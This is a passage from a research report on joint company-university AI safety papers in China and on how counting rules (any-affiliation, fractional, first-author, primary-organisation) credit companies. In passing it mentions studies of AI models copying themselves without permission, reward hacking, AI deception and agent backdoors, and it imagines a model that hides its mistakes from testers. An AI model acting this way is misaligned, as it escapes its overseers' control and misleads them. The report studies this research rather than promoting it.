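The laboratory can evidently do ambitious work without a company. Its researchers tested 21 models for a tendency to copy themselves without permission and found it in more than half. They also built AgentDoG, a set of models that monitor AI agents, flag unsafe behaviour and explain what went wrong, and assembled 500 hand-checked records of agents at work to evaluate it. AgentDoG builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama, yet the newsletter credits only the laboratory. Because the companies publish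 these models, researchers can study or modify them without a co-author at the company. Access to models therefore explains joint papers less well than it would if Chinese companies kept their models private.

*Oyster-I* is the clearest case of a company taking the lead. In *Constructive Security Alignment (CSA)*, HyperAI attributes the idea to Alibaba's security department, with Tsinghua and other universities. *Oyster-I* has 30 authors, and the first, Ranjie Duan, belongs to a group called Alibaba-AAIG on Hugging Face.

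The usual approach to safety is to refuse dangerous requests. This may stop someone with bad intentions, but it can also turn away a person in distress who needs help. The project began from this weakness, and *Oyster-I* describes a way to guide such people towards a safe outcome. The model estimates how the conversation will develop, identifies where an answer would become risky, and adjusts its reasoning accordingly.

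Any company with millions of ordinary users will have this problem, and it fits the company-work view's prediction that joint papers would address a firm's own products. However, it has little to do with catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

*Safe-SAIL* may have a connection to the same team. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally one for each recognisable concept, to find the features that relate to safety. Duan's Hugging Face account shows work on what appear to be sparse autoencoders for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under the name OysterAI. The shared technique suggests a link to *Safe-SAIL* but doesn't prove one. If these autoencoders did come from *Safe-SAIL*, the paper would be a case of university researchers and Alibaba staff examining one of Alibaba's own models.

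### How much of it is frontier safety research

Sorting the thirteen papers by topic gives these totals:

| Topic | With a frontier company | With another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | 3 | 2 |
| Borderline | 3 | 0 |
| Content safety | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 3 |

*The Missing Half*, *AI Deception* and *Super(ficial)-alignment* are the three papers with a frontier company that are clearly about frontier safety. Universities led all three, and Tencent co-authored them. Two more papers clearly about frontier safety were written with other companies. China Mobile co-authored a study of agents, and Microsoft co-authored a paper on chemical misuse.

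Three of the eight papers might or might not count as frontier safety research. The StepFun paper studies reward hacking, which could be dangerous in a powerful system, but the harm it measures is mostly bad writing. *SafeSci* would count if its questions are about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, and *Safe-SAIL* would count if the features it looks for relate to severe harms. The frontier total is therefore between three and six, depending on how these papers are classified. Concordia AI would also count the Peking study of agent backdoors, since *The State of AI Safety in China* treats resistance to attack as part of frontier safety.

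Even three in eight is probably too high for joint papers in general. *Oyster-I*, the only content safety paper, is one of the three that did not come from Concordia AI's lists. A search through all of Alibaba's and Tencent's papers with universities would probably find many more content safety papers. In its 2024 report, Concordia AI described the same emphasis in China's industry associations, whose new committees on AI *anquan* worked mainly on content and data security.

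## Who does the work on a joint paper

Tencent staff co-wrote all three frontier-company papers that are clearly about frontier safety, but the author lists don't show how they became involved. An engineer might have met the professor through a company grant, supervised one of the students or worked in a shared laboratory. These arrangements differ in who decides what to study, and some are hard to identify from the paper.

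The table gives an example of each of six arrangements. "Probably" marks an inference, and a dash means we found no published source for the terms.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who pays | Who supplies models and computing power | Who owns the results | Likely trace on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research fund (Tencent's Rhino-Bird fund) | Tencent lists topics and the professor picks one | Tencent | Tencent offers some computing power | Author, university and Tencent | A funding line |
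| Joint laboratory (ByteDance and Tsinghua) | Probably both, within an agreed field | — | — | — | The laboratory's name or both partners' names |
| Joint doctorate (Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University) | Probably the student and both supervisors | Alibaba, with partners in Singapore | Alibaba offers its research facilities | — | Two affiliations, or both supervisors as authors |
| Internship (Alibaba's Research Intern scheme) | Probably the company team | Probably Alibaba | Probably Alibaba | — | A footnote or second affiliation |
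| Professor with a company post (Zhang Bo of Tsinghua and RealAI) | The professor, in either role | — | — | — | Two affiliations, if the professor lists both |
| Student at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Probably the laboratory | — | The laboratory, often with other developers' models | — | The laboratory's name |

### Research funds for professors

Research funds have the clearest published rules. Tencent set up the Rhino-Bird fund in 2013 with the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society. For the 2023 round, CCF (2023) listed 28 topics in five areas. Early-career academics could apply to work on one topic, and 20 to 30 winners would each receive 150,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $21,000 to $28,000) for a year.

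The winner leads the project and brings in students, so people at the university probably do most of the research. But the author, the university and Tencent jointly own any papers, patents and code, and a contract sets the details. Papers must carry the words "Sponsored by CCF-Tencent Open Fund".

An author list can understate a company's role as well as exaggerate it. The rules do not require a Tencent employee among the authors, so Tencent could set the topic, pay for the research and own part of the result, yet be named only in the acknowledgements. The paper would then not count as a joint paper.

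Baidu's Pinecone fund has the same three-way ownership. In the 2024 round, CCF (2024) asked reviewers to consider whether applicants could use Baidu's PaddlePaddle software and Ernie models, and winners had to report on their experience with PaddlePaddle. Baidu evidently wanted more researchers to use its tools, regardless of their findings.

Z.ai's 2022 fund also shared ownership three ways, but a separate sponsor, the supercomputing company Paratera, provided the computing power, according to CCF (2022). One suggested topic was how to make language models more robust, since CCF (2022) considered their weaknesses a potential security threat. Applicants could also propose their own topics.

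Z.ai's current fund, which it runs with a Ministry of Education research centre, is about education. Topics in its 2026 guide include models for particular subjects, AI "digital employees" for universities and new teaching methods. The word *anquan* appears in the topic lists only as an example of an academic discipline, next to chemical engineering.

Tencent's topics are closer to its products. A list of 39 topics from 2025, apparently for the Rhino-Bird fund, includes paying with a palm scan on WeChat and ranking video search results. The security topics cover criminal gangs on WeChat, content moderation, cyberattacks, bots that imitate people and ways to verify an AI agent's identity.

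None of these topics concerns loss of control. The closest is a suggestion to align agents' decisions with human preferences, as part of a project to make agents better at general problem-solving. Applicants may widen the topics, but if such a grant paid for a paper on loss of control, the idea probably came from the professor.

Closer collaboration can follow a grant. Winners could apply for GPU servers in Tencent's cloud (CCF, 2022). They could also become visiting scholars, who work beside a Tencent team for weeks at a time and see real products and data, according to Tencent's 2020 outline of the scheme. In follow-on projects, the academic and the Tencent team choose each other and agree on the research and the budget (CCF, 2022).

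Tencent staff are much more likely to do part of the research at this stage. A partnership with the same professor could therefore fit the academic view in its first year and the company-work view in its third.

### Joint laboratories

In October 2024, ByteDance and Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) opened the SIA Lab. The lab studies large language models, and its aims include better AI for internet applications, according to ByteDance (2024). In March 2025, it released a system for training language models with reinforcement learning, according to Tsinghua AIR's half-year review.

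Such an agreement settles the general field, but either partner may still choose the individual projects. According to ByteDance, a Peking University professor, Xuanzhe Liu, directs the company's joint laboratory with the university. This suggests that the university has real influence over the work. However, the laboratory studies the system software that large models need, so neither of these laboratories focuses mainly on safety.

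Tsinghua AIR also works with ByteDance's competitors. In February 2025, a month before the SIA Lab release, it and Alibaba Cloud published a method for training AI agents. This resembles the pattern expected under the academic view, in which the same academics work with different companies, although it involves a whole institute rather than one professor.

### Joint doctorates and internships

A joint doctorate gives a company several years with the same student. Under Alibaba's programme with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, each student has at least one supervisor from the university and a co-supervisor from Alibaba, according to BioSpectrum Asia (2022). Students can also work at Alibaba's research facilities. *Alibaba Launches PhD Scholarship Program in Singapore* (Liao, 2018) reported that the scholarship covered tuition and paid 5,000 Singapore dollars (about $3,600) a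 month.

The two supervisors might be the last two authors on the student's papers. Nanyang is one of the universities listed on Alibaba's *Oyster-I*, but there is no evidence that the paper came from this programme.

Internships are shorter, and companies publish less about them. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page *Alibaba Innovative Research (AIR)* lists a Research Intern scheme for doctoral students alongside Alibaba's grants for academics. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's AIR Program Solicits This Year's Projects*, academics and Alibaba engineers together define the problems for grant-funded research, and Alibaba supplies business cases. One project at the university used radio tags to track behaviour in shops.

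A grant pays for a project that a professor leads at a university, while an intern usually joins a company team that already has work to do. The intern's contract normally settles who owns the code and whether the student may publish, but readers of the paper never see it.

### Professors with company posts

Some professors also hold a company post, as Zhang Bo of Tsinghua does at RealAI. The paper about image attacks in the previous section's sample lists both Tsinghua and RealAI. Zhang could have suggested that project in either role, or had nothing to do with it.

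When a professor works for both a university and a company, his contracts with them would determine who pays for the work and who owns the result. Readers can see the connection only if the professor lists both affiliations or they look up his career.

Repeated joint papers are not enough to show that a professor owns shares in the partner company. Tsinghua AIR has developed biomedical models with a small company, Shuimu Molecules, since at least 2023, and the two have published several papers together at leading conferences. A professor's shares in Shuimu could explain this, but so could a shared interest in drug research.

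### Students at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Students can also work outside their university, at a state-backed laboratory. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji universities who test well-known language models at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They use algorithms to search for questions that expose a model's weaknesses, and experts refine the questions. One question is about the geography of a nonexistent desert in central Africa, the "Azkaban Desert".

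The laboratory probably chooses this work, since testing models is one of its regular activities. By August 2025, it had evaluated the safety of nearly 100 large models. A resulting paper might name the laboratory and a university but no company, even if every model in it came from a company. The article does not mention who pays the students or owns their results.

The laboratory also influences research elsewhere. In 2025 it and the city's science commission invited proposals on set topics, such as models that keep updating themselves. The commission's notice (2025) offered 500,000 yuan per project for the first year, well above a Rhino-Bird grant. Any organisation in Shanghai could apply for these topics, apparently including companies. A company named on a paper from this scheme may therefore have received research money rather than provided it.

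Other state-backed laboratories have companies among their founders. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba built Zhejiang Lab together, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang Lab launches fund for top young overseas talents*. If an author lists only Zhejiang Lab as an affiliation, the paper does not show Alibaba's part in the lab.

### Who leads joint papers across AI

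*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on who leads joint papers. It covers 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two leading AI conferences. These papers span all of AI, so the results may not hold for safety research.

Publishers' databases often omit affiliations, so Yamauchi and Katsurai worked from the papers themselves:

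1. A program called GROBID extracted the authors' affiliations from each PDF.
2. A second program, S2AFF, matched them to entries in the Research Organization Registry, which sorts institutions into eight types. Only the type "Company" counted as industry. Everything else, including government bodies and nonprofits, counted as academic.
3. For names without a good match, the researchers compared the results of three automatic methods. Where the methods disagreed, people looked up the institution.

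A paper counted as joint if it listed at least one company affiliation and at least one academic one. Shanghai AI Laboratory would probably count as academic, so a ByteDance paper with the laboratory would be classified the same way as one with Fudan University.

The method identified 1,919 joint papers, about 9% of the total. Another 18,353 had no company author, and companies wrote the remaining 277 alone. So about 87% of the papers with a company author also had an academic one. Companies normally published with a university at these conferences, so a joint paper was not a sign of unusual commitment to its subject.

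These institutions had the most joint papers:

| Company | Joint papers | Academic institution | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia | 612 | Zhejiang University | 321 |
| Alibaba | 544 | Tsinghua University | 303 |
| Microsoft and Microsoft Research | 407 | Peking University | 265 |
| Tencent | 203 | University of Science and Technology of China | 234 |
| Meta | 98 | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 207 |

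Eight of the top ten academic institutions in Yamauchi and Katsurai's study are Chinese. They count nine, but one of those, Nanyang Technological University, is in Singapore. They also count Microsoft Research Asia as Chinese. It is in China but belongs to an American company, so Alibaba is the leading Chinese-owned company. Alibaba often worked with Zhejiang University, and its joint papers fell from 137 in 2021 to 61 in 2023. DeepSeek began only in 2023, so the study offers little evidence about how the newest companies work with universities.

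Academic and company first authors were equally common on joint papers in 2010. The academic share peaked in 2012 and has been about 80% since then. Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that academics mainly lead these collaborations.

They also trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers with no company co-author. Tested on equal numbers of each, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. They suggest that companies' practical needs may have little effect on the content of joint papers.

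Both results are what we would expect if the academic view were right, but the abstract test is weak evidence. A company and a university may want the same research for different reasons, and readers can't tell from an abstract who proposed it. The 80% figure has a different problem, because it depends on what we can infer from a first author's affiliation.

### When the first author is an intern

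Suppose a doctoral student takes a nine-month, full-time internship at an AI company. A manager there asks the student to find out whether the company's unreleased model hides its mistakes from testers. The student runs the experiments on the company's computers and discusses them with the manager every week. The student's professor comments on a draft. On the paper, the student is the first author and lists the university before the company, and the professor is the last author.

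The student wrote this paper, but the company chose the question, supervised the experiments, and supplied the model and the computing power. The university provided the student's training and some comments. A reader who relies on author order would still call the research university-led.

A student can honestly list the university first, since that is where they will earn their degree. The university may also expect this order when the student submits the paper as part of a thesis.

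The university's claim would be much stronger if the student had arrived with the question from an unfinished thesis chapter, kept meeting the professor every week and used a model that anyone can download. The company would then have provided a desk, a salary and some computing power for research that the student would probably have done anyway.

One way to tell the two versions apart is to ask what would have happened without each institution. In the original story, the company could have given the project to an intern from another university, but no university could have studied the unreleased model without the company's permission. In the altered version, the student could have taken the project elsewhere.

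This test treats the student as replaceable, which may seem unfair because the student did most of the work. That work is a reason to credit the student, but it does not make the university responsible for the research. The test also gives no clear answer when the project needed both the professor's idea and the company's model, and a paper like that is shared work regardless of author order.

Yamauchi and Katsurai do not explain how they classified first authors with both kinds of affiliation, and I found no count of interns among them. If three in eight of the academic first authors were in the original student's position, companies would have led half of the joint papers rather than a fifth. Three in eight seems high for a whole field but could be realistic for research that needs a company's own models.

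The safety papers from the previous section don't look much like the intern's case. Full author details are available for four of the papers with a frontier company, and none of the four has an internship footnote or studies a model from its company co-authors. An author may still have been an intern, since footnotes are voluntary, and company staff may have done much of the work. But the universities could have done this research without the companies' permission, so their claim to have led it is much stronger than in the intern's case.

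## How counting rules assign a joint paper

*Reward Shaping*, a 2025 paper on reward hacking, has seven authors, three of whom list StepFun as their affiliation. The first and last authors work at an institute in Sofia. StepFun gets credit for a whole paper if every affiliation counts in full, three-sevenths of a paper if credit is split equally among authors, and nothing if only the first or last author counts. All three counts are valid. The choice of rule matters a great deal for joint papers because company staff are often in the middle of the author list.

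### Five rules

The table gives the credit a company would receive for a single paper under each rule.

| Rule | Company's credit for one paper | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation | 1 if any author lists the company, otherwise 0 | How many papers did the company take part in? |
| Fractional | The company's share of the authors | How much of the work did company staff do, if every author did the same amount? |
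| First-author | 1 if the first author lists the company, otherwise 0 | Where does the person who probably did most of the work belong? |
| Last-author | 1 if the last author lists the company, otherwise 0 | Where does the probable supervisor belong? |
| Primary-organisation | 1 if the company led the paper, otherwise 0 | Which institution is most responsible for the research? |

Authors with two affiliations complicate all of these except the first. The usual solution is to split the person in half. For fractional counting, this gives:

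company's credit = (c + d/2) / n

Under fractional counting, the company's share of a paper is (c + d/2)/n, where c is the number of authors who list only the company, d is the number who list the company and one other institution, and n is the total number of authors. If two of a paper's eight authors list only the company and one lists both the company and a university, the company gets 2.5/8, or about 0.31 of a paper. Under first-author counting, a first author with both affiliations gives the company half a paper.

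Primary-organisation counting requires someone to judge which institution led the work, using the author order, the corresponding author and any statement of who did what. Two careful people may disagree, but this is the only one of the five rules that can credit the company when an intern spends nine months studying its unreleased model and lists the university first. First-author and last-author counting would both favour the university. To credit the company, though, the judge has to know how the work was done. Judges rarely do, and finding out for hundreds of papers would take a very long time.

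Any-affiliation counting requires only a list of the institutions on a paper, while fractional counting requires someone to match every author to an institution. That is impossible from a newsletter that lists "Shanghai AI Laboratory, ByteDance" and no names. The smaller amount of information required may be one reason any-affiliation counts are so common.

Any-affiliation credits can add up to more than the number of papers, so summing the companies' totals doesn't give a reliable paper count. The eight papers in the earlier sample that a frontier company co-wrote produce nine credits, because both Alibaba and Tencent contributed to the survey *AI Deception*.

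### An invented company

Suppose a company and a university produce ten papers, each with eight authors. On five, the second and third authors are company engineers and the rest are from the university. On two, the first author is a student who lists both institutions, the next three are company staff, and the last four are from the university. One paper has six company authors, including the first and the last three. The remaining two have no company authors.

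The company's credit would be:

| Papers | Any-affiliation | Fractional | First-author | Last-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with engineers in places 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 × 2/8 = 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Two with a double-affiliated first author | 2 | 2 × 3.5/8 = 0.875 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 0 |
| One with six company authors | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Two with no company authors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **2.875** | **2** | **1** |

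Under primary-organisation counting, a judge who saw only the front pages would probably credit the company with one paper. If the judge then learned that the company had set the two students' questions and supervised their work, the total would rise to three.

So a writer could truthfully say that the company took part in 80% of this research, or that it supervised 10% of it. A reader who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the company from one who saw only the second.

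The five papers with two engineers in the middle of the author list account for most of the gap. They count as five papers under the first rule, 1.25 under the second and zero under the others. Which rule is right therefore depends largely on what second and third authors do, which the author list doesn't show.

The exact division of credit matters less. Equal shares seem unfair to a first author who ran most of the experiments, so one might count the first and last authors twice. Each paper would then have ten shares instead of eight, and the company's total would fall from 2.875 to 2.6, a small change compared with the difference between eight papers and one.

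Counting by first or last author reduces a company's credit only when its staff tend to be in the middle of the author list. If a company researcher is first, a company manager is last and six university students are in between, the company gets a full paper under either rule but only a quarter of a paper under fractional counting.

Fractional counting can also mislead when teams differ in size. If the university added four more students to one of the five papers, the company's share of that paper would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though its engineers had done the same work. Very long author lists make this worse, since they often include people who only gave comments.

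### Why credit only the leader?

The best reason to look for a leader is that a company can get its name on a paper by doing very little. *AI Deception* has 59 authors, including three from Alibaba and one from Tencent. Under any-affiliation counting, Tencent gets as much credit for that one author as it would for a paper produced entirely by its own staff.

Three of the real joint papers show what happens under different rules. The figures treat every company author as belonging only to the company:

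| Paper | Company authors | Any-affiliation | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Shaping* | 3 of 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| *AI Deception* | 4 of 59 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **0.87** | **0** |

Three papers are far too few to generalize about Chinese companies, but the pattern resembles the invented company's, with a large any-affiliation total, a modest fractional total and no credit for leading.

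The table also shows that a counting rule doesn't have to credit only the leader to avoid rewarding a minor contribution. Fractional counting already reduces the companies' credit for *AI Deception* to 7% of a paper. *Super(ficial)-alignment* had eight authors, three of them from the companies, so giving the companies no credit for it would have to be justified on other grounds.

One argument for assigning a joint paper to the institution that led it is that a company with three of the eight authors did not necessarily make three-eighths of the decisions. If the professor chose the question and would have pursued it without the company, the company provided labour for someone else's research. In that case, counting the projects that companies led is a better way to find out whether companies start safety projects.

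Another argument for counting papers by who led them is that companies would find it harder to inflate their totals. If regulators or investors began to rank companies by their joint safety papers, a company could raise its any-affiliation total by lending one engineer to each of twenty university projects. Leading twenty projects would be harder, although a company could still ask for one of its managers to be listed as last author, and some professors might agree in return for funding.

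The main objection to crediting only the leader is that a company that did nearly half the work gets no credit. If university partners claim the first and corresponding author positions because they need them more, as the company-work view suggests, these errors will mostly go against the company, and a larger sample won't remove them. Errors in both directions might not matter, because they would partly cancel out over hundreds of papers.

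It seems best to choose the counting rule to suit the question. Fractional counting is a reasonable way to estimate how much safety research a company's staff do, and primary-organisation counting is a better way to estimate how much the company starts. An any-affiliation total is useful mainly as an upper limit, since a company named on only four papers can't have led more than four.

### Concordia AI's rule

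Concordia AI's 2024 list of key safety groups used a variation on last-author counting that applied a threshold rather than adding up credit. To qualify, a group needed one member who was an anchor author (one of the last two or three names) on at least three papers.

The invented company would not qualify as a key group, because its staff are among the last three authors on only one of the ten papers. It would qualify if one of its engineers were seventh instead of third on three of the five papers, even though its totals under any-affiliation, fractional, first-author and last-author counting would stay the same.

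Under Concordia AI's wording, anchor authors could be the last two names on a paper or the last three, and the difference affects real papers. *Super(ficial)-alignment* has eight authors, and its last Tencent author is sixth. *Reward Shaping* has seven, and its last StepFun author is fifth. Both are third from last, so each company has an anchor author only if the last three names count.

Requiring one person to anchor three papers probably favours universities too. A professor is usually near the end of the author list on everything their group publishes. At a company, several managers may share this role or move to other projects. A company whose three managers had each anchored two papers would miss the list despite having six in total, while a professor with three would be on it.

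The 11 groups that qualified in May 2024 were two fewer than on the previous list, from October 2023. Concordia AI had since raised the bar to three papers in a year, and it made these changes:

- It removed five groups that had not published enough relevant work.
- It merged two Tsinghua groups because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both.
- It added four groups: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision laboratory at Peking University, an AI security laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory.

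The list of key groups became shorter while the field grew. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted an average of nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that. The number of key groups is therefore a poor measure of growth. Concordia AI recognised this when it wrote that more Chinese groups were taking an interest in safety.

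The list also does not show how many institutions were involved. Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong each had two groups on it, so the 11 groups belonged to at most eight institutions. At least two of these were companies, ByteDance and Microsoft (through Microsoft Research Asia). Each had one group, so together they made up 18% of the groups but at least a quarter of the institutions.

ByteDance's inclusion may have depended on how safety was defined. *The State of AI Safety in China* mentions three papers from its Responsible AI team, two on unlearning and one on watermarks for machine-written text. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed one of the unlearning papers among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. A stricter definition of frontier safety would exclude the watermarking paper, leaving ByteDance with two named papers, one short of the three required,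 although the team may have written others that Concordia AI did not highlight.

Concordia AI also looked at how distinguished the anchor authors were. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or was among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI used these measures to predict the quality of future safety research, but called them incomplete and slow to reflect changes. They also measure senior people, so a company engineer who designed the key experiment but was listed third would have had no effect on the group's score.

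Before dividing credit, a counter has to decide whether a paper is Chinese at all, and this choice affects every total. Concordia AI's database includes papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". *Reward Shaping* has seven authors, and at least four list Chinese institutions, three at StepFun and one at Fudan. Someone who counts authors would probably include it, while someone who looks at the first and last authors would call it a Bulgarian paper. If the counter leaves such papers out, StepFun gets no credit for them under any rule.

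These results are more than two years old. The monthly averages imply that the database contained about 130 papers in May 2024, and by November 2025 it had more than 700. If those figures are comparable, Chinese authors were adding around 30 papers a month, twice the rate of early 2024. At that rate, more groups would presumably reach three papers in a year. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report and an interactive website on 14 July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China*. The 2024 list is therefore best treated as a record of the field at an early stage.

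### Where to put Shanghai AI Laboratory

All of these rules assign a paper to an institution. Comparing companies with universities then requires classifying each institution, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is hard to classify. It accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk, so it is too large to ignore.

The "one in ten" share may itself depend on a counting rule. In the three issues of Concordia AI's newsletter discussed earlier, the laboratory is listed on eight of the 26 technical papers, or 31%. The newsletter covers selected papers, and the laboratory may produce more of the ones that the editors find interesting. It may also have become more active recently. Or the "one in ten" may include only papers that the laboratory led, whereas the newsletter lists every institution involved.

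The laboratory trains models, publishes benchmarks and runs OpenCompass, which IAPS describes as a widely used platform for evaluating AI models, including on some safety benchmarks from other groups. In 2026 the laboratory also released Shu'an, a platform for AI safety.

The institute also has a role in government policy. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. ChinaTalk calls the group arguably China's most consequential AI safety body. A professor might also chair such a group, but few run an institute that trains models to compete with those the standards cover.

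A study that sorts institutions into only two types will usually count the laboratory as academic. Yamauchi and Katsurai's method for conference papers probably would do so. The 26 newsletter papers show how much this can change the count.

| Treatment of the laboratory | Papers with an "industry" institution | Papers with none |
|---|---|---|
| As academia | 5 of 26 (19%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| As industry | 12 of 26 (46%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

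Giving the laboratory its own category separates the papers into four that list a company but not the laboratory, seven that list the laboratory but no company, one (*SafeSci*) that lists both, and 14 that list neither. The category adds only one line to a table, and it avoids presenting seven papers from a state-backed institute as evidence about companies or universities.

How a counting rule classifies a company's partner doesn't affect the company's own total. ByteDance gets the same credit for *SafeSci* whether its partner is a university, a state-backed laboratory or another company. A division into "companies" and "everyone else" is therefore adequate for measuring how much companies do. But a reader who takes "everyone else" to mean universities will wrongly credit professors with the work of state-backed laboratories.

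State funding alone can't justify a separate category for state-backed laboratories in China, where Peking and Tsinghua are state universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory differs from these universities because it awards no degrees, has a mission to support the AI industry and builds its own large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another government-backed institute, also trains its own models, such as Emu3.5. Zhejiang Lab is harder to classify because Alibaba helped to found it. Alibaba would get no credit for the lab's papers if a count treated the lab as academic, but too much if the count treated it as a company.

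Double affiliations make the boundaries even less clear. A Fudan student who works at Shanghai AI Laboratory may list both, in which case fractional counting gives each institution half of the student. This split affects the totals only if the study puts the laboratory in a third category, because a study with two categories counts both halves as academic. If the laboratory chose the question and supplied the computing power, half is too little credit for it, as it would be for a company in the same position.

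Concordia AI's partnership with the laboratory probably didn't influence the 2024 list of key groups much, because the rule of three anchored papers leaves little room for favouritism. It could have more influence on which papers are included in the database or the newsletter, because someone has to judge their relevance.

*The State of AI Safety in China* sensibly distinguishes state-backed laboratories from both universities and private industry, but some people who use its data will not. A judge would probably name Shanghai AI Laboratory as the primary organisation for *SafeSci*. If the judge then had to choose between academia and industry, the paper would count as academic, although no university led it.

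## Whether a fairer count narrows the gap with Western companies

Staff at Western AI companies also join projects that other people lead, so a rule that credits only the leader reduces Western totals too. The clearest figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which describes a tracker of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers and had at least one author on 107. Crediting only the leader therefore cuts Google DeepMind's total by 65 papers, or 61%.

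A more generous rule would raise the totals of both Western and Chinese companies, so it would improve the Chinese companies' relative position only if their totals rose proportionally more.

### How the tracker assigns papers

The tracker's builders collected all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. They used a DeepSeek language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, which put 2,328 (4.2%) under AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. For 2025 it was 6.1%, close to the 6.4% that *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports from a different set of conferences, so the overall count is probably about right.

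The builders then searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and assigned each paper a primary organisation. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to an organisation on the list.

Companies faced a stricter test than others, since they were credited with leading a paper only if their own authors led it. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, might get the credit even if its member had only co-written or mentored the paper. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, could get credit from an acknowledgement alone. MATS came first with 48 papers and Mila second with 46, just ahead of Google DeepMind. The builders say that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's shares would rise significantly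 if secondary authors counted, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether Mila does more safety research than Google DeepMind.

OpenAI appears on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind was third with 42, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have led more than 42. OpenAI must have joined at least 32 papers without leading them.

The write-up names only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all Western companies, as publishers of safety papers. If the list contains no Chinese company, a safety paper that Alibaba led would be among the 1,700 or so with no listed organisation. A fairer counting rule would not correct this error, which is different from crediting Tsinghua with Alibaba's work. Alibaba would have zero papers under both rules, even if its staff had written some safety papers alone, unless the builders added it to the list.

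The list also covers a shrinking share of the field. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a listed organisation, compared with 150 of the 954 that the builders could check for 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the listed organisations, some of whom may well work at Chinese universities and companies.

For Western companies as well as Chinese ones, the tracker also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, which are a large part of safety research. It also defines safety more broadly than this report does. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, while scheming and deception have 34 and biological risk has three. A company could therefore have a high total without publishing anything on catastrophic misuse.

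### When a new rule narrows the gap

The effect of changing the rule depends on a simple ratio:

k = papers the company appears on / papers the company led

For Google DeepMind, k is 107/42, or about 2.5. A company that leads every paper it appears on has a k of 1, and k rises as its staff join more projects led by others.

Moving from primary-organisation to any-affiliation counting multiplies each company's total by its own k. The ratio between a Western and a Chinese company therefore changes as follows:

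new ratio = old ratio × (Western k / Chinese k)

If both companies have the same k, the ratio stays the same. It narrows only if the Chinese company's k is larger.

The table compares Google DeepMind's real figures with two invented Chinese companies, each of which led ten papers.

| Invented company | Papers led | Papers it appears on | k | Google DeepMind's lead, counting papers led | Google DeepMind's lead, counting all appearances |
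|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which often joins university projects | 10 | 40 | 4 | 4.2 times | 2.7 times |
| B, which mostly runs its own projects | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 4.2 times | 7.1 times |

Counting every paper a company appears on, instead of only those it led, reduces the ratio of Google DeepMind's count to company A's but increases its ratio to company B's. The difference in the number of papers grows in both cases. Google DeepMind led 32 more papers than either company, but it appears on 67 more than A and 92 more than B. To bring the difference below 32, a company that led ten papers would have to appear on more than 75, which would require a k above 7.5.

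The ratio better measures whether a rule treats one side unfairly, because it accounts for the companies' different sizes. The difference is more useful for measuring how much more research the Western company takes part in.

Small totals make k unreliable. A company that led two papers and appears on eight has a k of 4. If someone decided on closer review that the company had led a third paper, its k would fall to 2.7, nearly the same as Google DeepMind's. If the company led no papers, k is undefined because the calculation divides by zero. Any rule that gave such a company some credit would narrow the ratio, however little its staff had done.

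### How two Western studies treat joint papers

Two earlier studies counted Western companies' safety research in different ways. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included a paper if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation.

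This rule excludes most university-led papers with company staff in the middle of the author list. For example, *Super(ficial)-alignment* would count for Tencent, and *Reward Shaping* for StepFun, only if the company had put the paper on its website. *Oyster-I* would count for Alibaba because its first author works there.

However, the rule favors companies in one respect, because the first author can list the company anywhere among their affiliations. A paper still counts as the company's if its first author is a student who lists a university first and the company where they interned second. Whether this is fairer than crediting the university depends on who chose the research question, as in the earlier example of the intern.

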